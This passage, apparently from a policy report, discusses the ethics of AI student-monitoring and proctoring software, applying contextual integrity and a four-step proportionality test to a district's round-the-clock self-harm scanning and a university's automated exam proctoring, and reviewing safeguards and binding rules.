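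In 2022, Wayne Holmes and colleagues proposed a framework specifically for AI in education. Han and colleagues summarise it as covering privacy, data security, fairness, bias, autonomy, transparency, accountability and inclusion. Students in an experiment by Han's team ranked autonomy and privacy as their top two concerns. A list like this helps a school notice problems, but the school can't use it to decide whether to go ahead when protecting one value means giving up some of another.

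Recent American proposals for K-12 schools are more specific. Ray and Boitey want independent tests, published error rates, a ban on risk scores based on academic and disciplinary records, and strict limits on what schools share with the police. They also want schools to tell families about facial recognition and other biometric systems at least as clearly as they now ask permission to use a child's photograph. CDT relies more on existing law, including civil rights law and the federal monitoring requirement, which CDT reads narrowly.

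Hurkadli and Stewart treat data minimisation (collecting, using and keeping as little data as possible) as a foundation for any other protection. Neither of the main federal privacy laws fully requires it, but some states have gone further. California prohibits educational technology companies from selling students' information or building profiles of them for non-educational purposes, and at least 20 other states have similar laws. A 2022 Minnesota law bars schools and companies from tracking location, recording sound or images, or following web browsing on school devices. But it makes exceptions for imminent threats and for compliance with other laws, so a district that wrongly believes federal law requires it to track every student could claim an exception.

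*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Anthropic signed legally binding agreements with the American Federation of Teachers and its New York branch in autumn 2026. Anthropic's agreement limits its use of student data to authorised educational purposes, lets schools decide how long to keep the data, and requires the company to tell families where its products fall short. Both companies supply general AI tools rather than specialising in student monitoring, so the contracts are more useful as a model for agreements with monitoring companies such as Gaggle than as a check on those companies.

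Gaggle and GoGuardian were among the companies that signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary commitment to good practice with student data. The Future of Privacy Forum retired the pledge in 2025, and one of its vice presidents said that privacy problems had shifted, partly because of AI, as Mollenkamp (2025) reports in *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* GoGuardian said the change would not affect its practices. The company may keep its promises anyway, but its answer also suggests that the pledge did little to constrain it.

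### Children, parents and adult students

A school has a duty of care towards children, some of whom are too young to judge what is dangerous, so it may sometimes protect a pupil against the pupil's wishes. It shares that authority with parents, who may want more monitoring than the school does or none at all. The duty is to protect children effectively, so it supports monitoring only as far as monitoring works, a limit that companies' advertising tends to leave out.

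Universities mostly teach adults, who can normally refuse help meant for their own good. Jisc sees little reason to keep monitoring the wellbeing of a student who objects, because the monitoring is for that student's benefit. Exam monitoring is different because cheating harms other people. It devalues honest students' degrees, and a nurse who qualified by cheating could hurt patients. Even John Stuart Mill, a philosopher known for defending individual liberty, accepted that society may restrict people to prevent harm to others.

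A university therefore has a stronger case for supervising an adult's exam than for reading the same person's email for signs of despair. In a school, checking messages for such signs may be easier to justify than supervising a quiz, since preventing a child's suicide matters more than preventing cheating. But age doesn't separate the two groups neatly, since some pupils are 18 and some university students are 17. A university may also have a legal obligation to intervene when its data show that a student is at risk.

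### Deciding when principles conflict

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. She describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. Suppose a girl writes to a friend that she feels hopeless. Most people would accept the friend telling a counsellor out of worry. If software instead copies the message to a company's reviewer, who passes it to a police officer, the same words reach different recipients on different terms.

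When the school board in Lawrence, Kansas, renewed its contract with Gaggle in 2024, members answered a privacy concern by citing a policy that nobody should expect privacy in district email, according to *School board renews AI surveillance software for $53,000* (2024) in the high school's newspaper, LHS Budget. Under contextual integrity, such a notice may not be enough, because telling students that the norm has changed doesn't make the change right.

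Jisc applies a similar test when a university wants to reuse old data. If the university already gives extra support to students whose parents didn't attend university, it can more easily use the information about their parents to offer wellbeing support. If it collected that information only for statistics, it would first have to change its privacy notice and could then use only data collected after the change.

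However, norms can change. Monitoring is now so common in American schools that many students expect it, and a district could claim that scanning has become normal. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. School is partly for asking questions and growing up, so if monitoring stops pupils from asking questions, that would count against it. This test helps to identify what is wrong with a practice, but a district still has to decide how much benefit would justify breaking a norm.

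Proportionality addresses that question more directly. Courts and regulators use it to judge intrusions on people's rights, in four steps:

- **Aim:** Is the purpose legitimate and specific?
- **Effectiveness:** Does the measure achieve it?
- **Necessity:** Would anything less intrusive work as well?
- **Balance:** Is the benefit greater than the harm that remains?

A measure has to pass every step, so if it doesn't work, there is no need to debate how much privacy it is worth. The decision is harder when nobody knows whether a measure works, which is usually the case with monitoring. A strict reading would forbid the measure until there is proof that it works. A more lenient reading, which the two cases below use, would allow a limited trial if the measure could plausibly work and the trial would help to find out whether it does.

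### A district that wants to scan accounts around the clock

Suppose a district with 10,000 pupils wants software to scan their school accounts day and night for signs of self-harm. Counsellors would answer alerts on school days. The district has nobody on duty at night or at weekends, so alerts at those times would go to the police.

**Aim.** Preventing self-harm is clearly legitimate. The district would have to use the software only for that purpose, because it can also look for swearing, cheating or violence. In the Lawrence debate, board member Bob Byers emphasised that Gaggle could also catch harmful plans that students made outside school. That may be a good purpose, but it needs a separate assessment, especially since planned attacks are so rare that nearly all flags for them would be false alarms.

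**Effectiveness.** Together, school staff's accounts and the study of counties that used Beacon justify a trial of scanning during the hours when a counsellor can respond, though they don't prove that it works. The case for scanning at night is weaker, because a police officer who has never met the pupil may be much less able to help.

**Necessity.** The district could start with the classroom programme that roughly halved reported suicide attempts in a European trial, and with an anonymous tip line, but these might still miss a pupil who tells nobody. Scanning only in school hours would be less intrusive than scanning all day, but it could miss many incidents. IAPP's *Student monitoring program raises surveillance questions* (2021) summarises an analysis of 1,300 Gaggle incident reports from Minneapolis, of which only a quarter arose during school hours. If the reports from outside school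 hours were as serious as the rest, a district that stopped scanning after school would lose about three-quarters of its useful alerts. Remote lessons during the pandemic may have raised the share outside school hours.

Neither the district nor its critics can therefore claim that daytime scanning works just as well. A compromise would be to scan at night only if a family agrees, to flag only explicit statements about suicide or self-harm, and to pay a trained person to be on call.

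**Balance.** The district's plan fails this test, if it hasn't already failed an earlier one. Most flags would probably be false alarms, and at night each could lead to police visiting a child's home. Some pupils would stop searching for help, and others might be outed to their parents. A one-year trial could pass if it ran only in school hours, monitored only for self-harm, and had a counsellor read every flag.

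The balance also depends on what monitoring costs. Sampath and Syed, two student campaigners who worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, found that the North Brunswick district had spent over $58,000 on one year of AI monitoring. They argue that the money should have gone to mental health support.

Suicides are too rare for the district to judge the trial by counting them. It could instead count how many flagged pupils received help they weren't already getting, and survey all pupils before and after the trial about whether they would tell an adult if they were in trouble.

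### A university that wants AI proctoring for a final exam

Suppose 300 accountancy students will sit a three-hour, closed-book final exam at home. The university wants every student to scan the room and be recorded by software that tracks their gaze and scores their behaviour.

**Aim.** Protecting honest students and the value of the degree is a legitimate aim. Collecting video to train the company's software is a different one, and Coghlan and colleagues think a university fails to respect students' autonomy if it doesn't find out about such uses and tell students about them.

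**Effectiveness.** Supervision probably reduces cheating, but the automated scores add much less. In the University of Louisville study, staff who watched only the recordings that the software ranked highly would have missed most of the suspected cheating. Software may still deter students who don't know how poorly it detects cheating, but a university that disclosed its error rates would lose some of that effect.

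**Necessity.** The university could hold the exam in a hall for students who live nearby and supervise the rest by live video call. If one person can watch 15 students, supervising all 300 by video would take 20 people three hours each, or 60 hours of work. With automated proctoring, if the Louisville rate of 18 percent applied, about 54 students would be rated medium or high priority. Reviewing their recordings for 20 minutes each would take 18 hours in total. The software would save 42 hours, which is a weak reason to score everyone's behaviour in one important exam. For 6,000 students it would save 840 hours, and the university might struggle to find enough supervisors.

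A live call also intrudes on privacy, because a stranger sees into the student's home. But for a student who lives four hours from campus and looks after children, it may be less of a burden than travelling. The least intrusive method can differ between students, so there is good reason to offer a choice.

Compulsory AI proctoring would fail the test of **balance** because it could lower very anxious students' marks and put students with dark skin under more suspicion, while missing much of the cheating. An exam hall with an optional webcam, a human supervisor and no room scan could pass. European law is more permissive about the gaze tracking, allowing it if the software doesn't infer emotions.

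Both verdicts depend on facts that could be different elsewhere:

| Case | If this were true | The verdict would change |
|---|---|---|
| District | A randomised trial showed that scanning reduces suicide attempts | Wider scanning would be easier to justify |
| District | Trained staff answered every alert, day and night | Night scanning might pass, at least for families who agree |
| District | Fewer pupils told adults about problems after scanning began | Even the daytime trial should stop |
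| University | No student could reach an exam hall | Webcam supervision could be compulsory |
| University | The software caught most cheating and flagged all skin tones equally | Automated flags might pass in very large courses |
| University | The exam counted for only 5 percent of the mark | No camera would be justified |

### Safeguards and their costs

Limiting the hours of monitoring is the simplest way to protect a pupil's life at home. The Minneapolis figures suggest that this may mean missing some warning signs, so a district that stops scanning at 4 p.m. should tell families whom to call for help after that.

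Human review protects students from the software's mistakes only if it happens before anyone acts on an alert, as the false weapon alert in Baltimore County showed. Under the University of Greenwich's *Learning Analytics Principles*, analytics may not inform significant action at an individual level without human intervention. Review also reduces privacy, because another person reads the message. A school counsellor would usually be a better reviewer than a stranger at the software company.

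A ban on automatic police contact has to cover the company as well as school staff. According to Mollenkamp, Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that districts may unknowingly authorise a company to give student data to the police if they don't read the contract carefully. The contract could allow the company to call emergency services only when a message describes an attempt in progress and nobody at the district answers.

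Deleting student data quickly limits what a leak can expose. GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (June 2026) reported on a federal order against a school software company after a breach involving the personal data of 10.1 million students. But a student who wants to challenge a flag needs the record, and so does anyone checking the software's accuracy. A district could delete harmless messages within days, keep disputed ones until the appeal ends, and store only anonymous counts after that.

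An appeal should let the student see what the software flagged and explain it, and someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should be able to correct the record. This works well for an accusation of cheating but does little for a student the school has already outed. Schools should therefore also decide in advance what they won't tell parents unless a child is in danger or the law requires it.

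Published error rates should include the share of flags that were false alarms and an estimate of how many students the software missed. Making that estimate requires checking some accounts that the software didn't flag. The district should also compare error rates across groups of students. In a small school, these figures could identify someone, so the district may have to combine several years of data or combine the school's figures with those of other schools.

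Finally, every programme needs a date on which it ends unless somebody renews it. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that a school may be unable to give up a system once it is part of daily routines, and recommends introducing AI gradually. Bournemouth University's *JISC Learning Analytics Code of Practice* (2023) schedules its own next review for 11 months after publication. An end date is stronger than a review date, because monitoring then stops even if nobody reviews it.

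### Do such principles bind anyone?

Critics say that ethical principles for AI are too vague to use, and Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. A district could, for example, endorse dignity, fairness and transparency without changing how it scans. *Six Practical Recommendations Enabling Ethical Use of Predictive Learning Analytics* (2023) describes most studies of ethics in learning analytics as conceptual and as representing mainly institutions' views.

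Slade and Prinsloo partly accept this. They think it would be almost impossible to write detailed rules that suit every institution, so each should derive its own from general principles. Bournemouth did something like this when it based its policy on Jisc's code. However, this approach also allows an institution to set rules that are easy for it to meet.

Some institutions have nevertheless stopped or refused monitoring. The University of California, Berkeley, stopped allowing online exam proctoring in April 2020, according to a student newspaper headline cited in *Examining the Examiners* (2021). The pandemic had just closed exam halls, and the need for remote supervision was at its greatest. A campaign persuaded the Florida school board to stop sharing pupils' records with the police. In October 2026, Cleveland's school district decided not to extend a contract for cameras that read car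 number plates, after activists objected, according to *Activists cheer Cleveland schools decision not to extend Flock camera contract* (Morris, 2026).

These decisions show that monitoring can be reversed, but not that a published framework caused the change. In Florida and Cleveland, organised opposition probably mattered more. Principles have had their clearest effect where someone could enforce them. The Swedish regulator that fined a school board over facial recognition relied partly on proportionality. New York State bans facial recognition in schools but still allows them to use other biometric technology, such as fingerprint scanners in lunch queues.

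The Lawrence school district shows how easily a district can appear to end monitoring when it has only switched software, in this case from Gaggle to ManagedMethods. It signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023. When the board renewed the contract in 2024, the only member to vote against it was worried about creativity, because art students had lost some of their work to the software before the district found a way to return the files. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reports that the district let the contract expire in summer 2025. The newspaper's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that the district didn't mention ManagedMethods in court documents, and that the superintendent didn't answer when the newspaper asked why.

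A promise to stop using Gaggle would therefore have changed little for Lawrence's students. A binding rule has to cover the scanning of students' accounts rather than a particular product, and set what happens if the district does nothing. For example, a school board could ban software from scanning students' accounts after 30 June unless its members have seen the year's error rates and voted in public to continue.
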